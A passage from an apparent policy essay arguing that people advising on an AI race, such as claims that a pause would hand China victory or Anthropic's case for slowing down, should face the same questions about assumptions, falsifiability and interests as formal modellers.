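It would be perverse if a modeller had to fill in a page of caveats while a commentator could simply assert that a pause would hand victory to China. Anyone who offers advice about an AI race should have to answer a few of the same questions:

- What do you expect each developer or government to do, and why?
- What would they do if we did nothing?
- Which of your assumptions, if false, would reverse your advice?
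- What could happen in the next year that would show you were wrong?
- Who is paying you, and what do they gain if we agree?

The Speaker of the US House of Representatives has argued that a moratorium would give China a competitive edge. An official could ask how many months of its lead the US would lose, whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, and how likely a lead of that size is to bring victory. Officials should also test Amodei's case for slowing down by asking what rivals would do after evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had slowed down, and what Anthropic itself would gain.

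The permitted uses of models should also apply to arguments made without equations. Any untested argument can raise a question, but it can't show that one policy is better than another. Practical experience can justify more trust. A vet who has dealt with dozens of outbreaks has seen many predictions turn out right or wrong, and officials can ask for that record. Nobody has comparable experience of a race to advanced AI, but people who have inspected laboratories, negotiated arms agreements or run safety tests inside AI companies know parts of the problem that the race models leave out.
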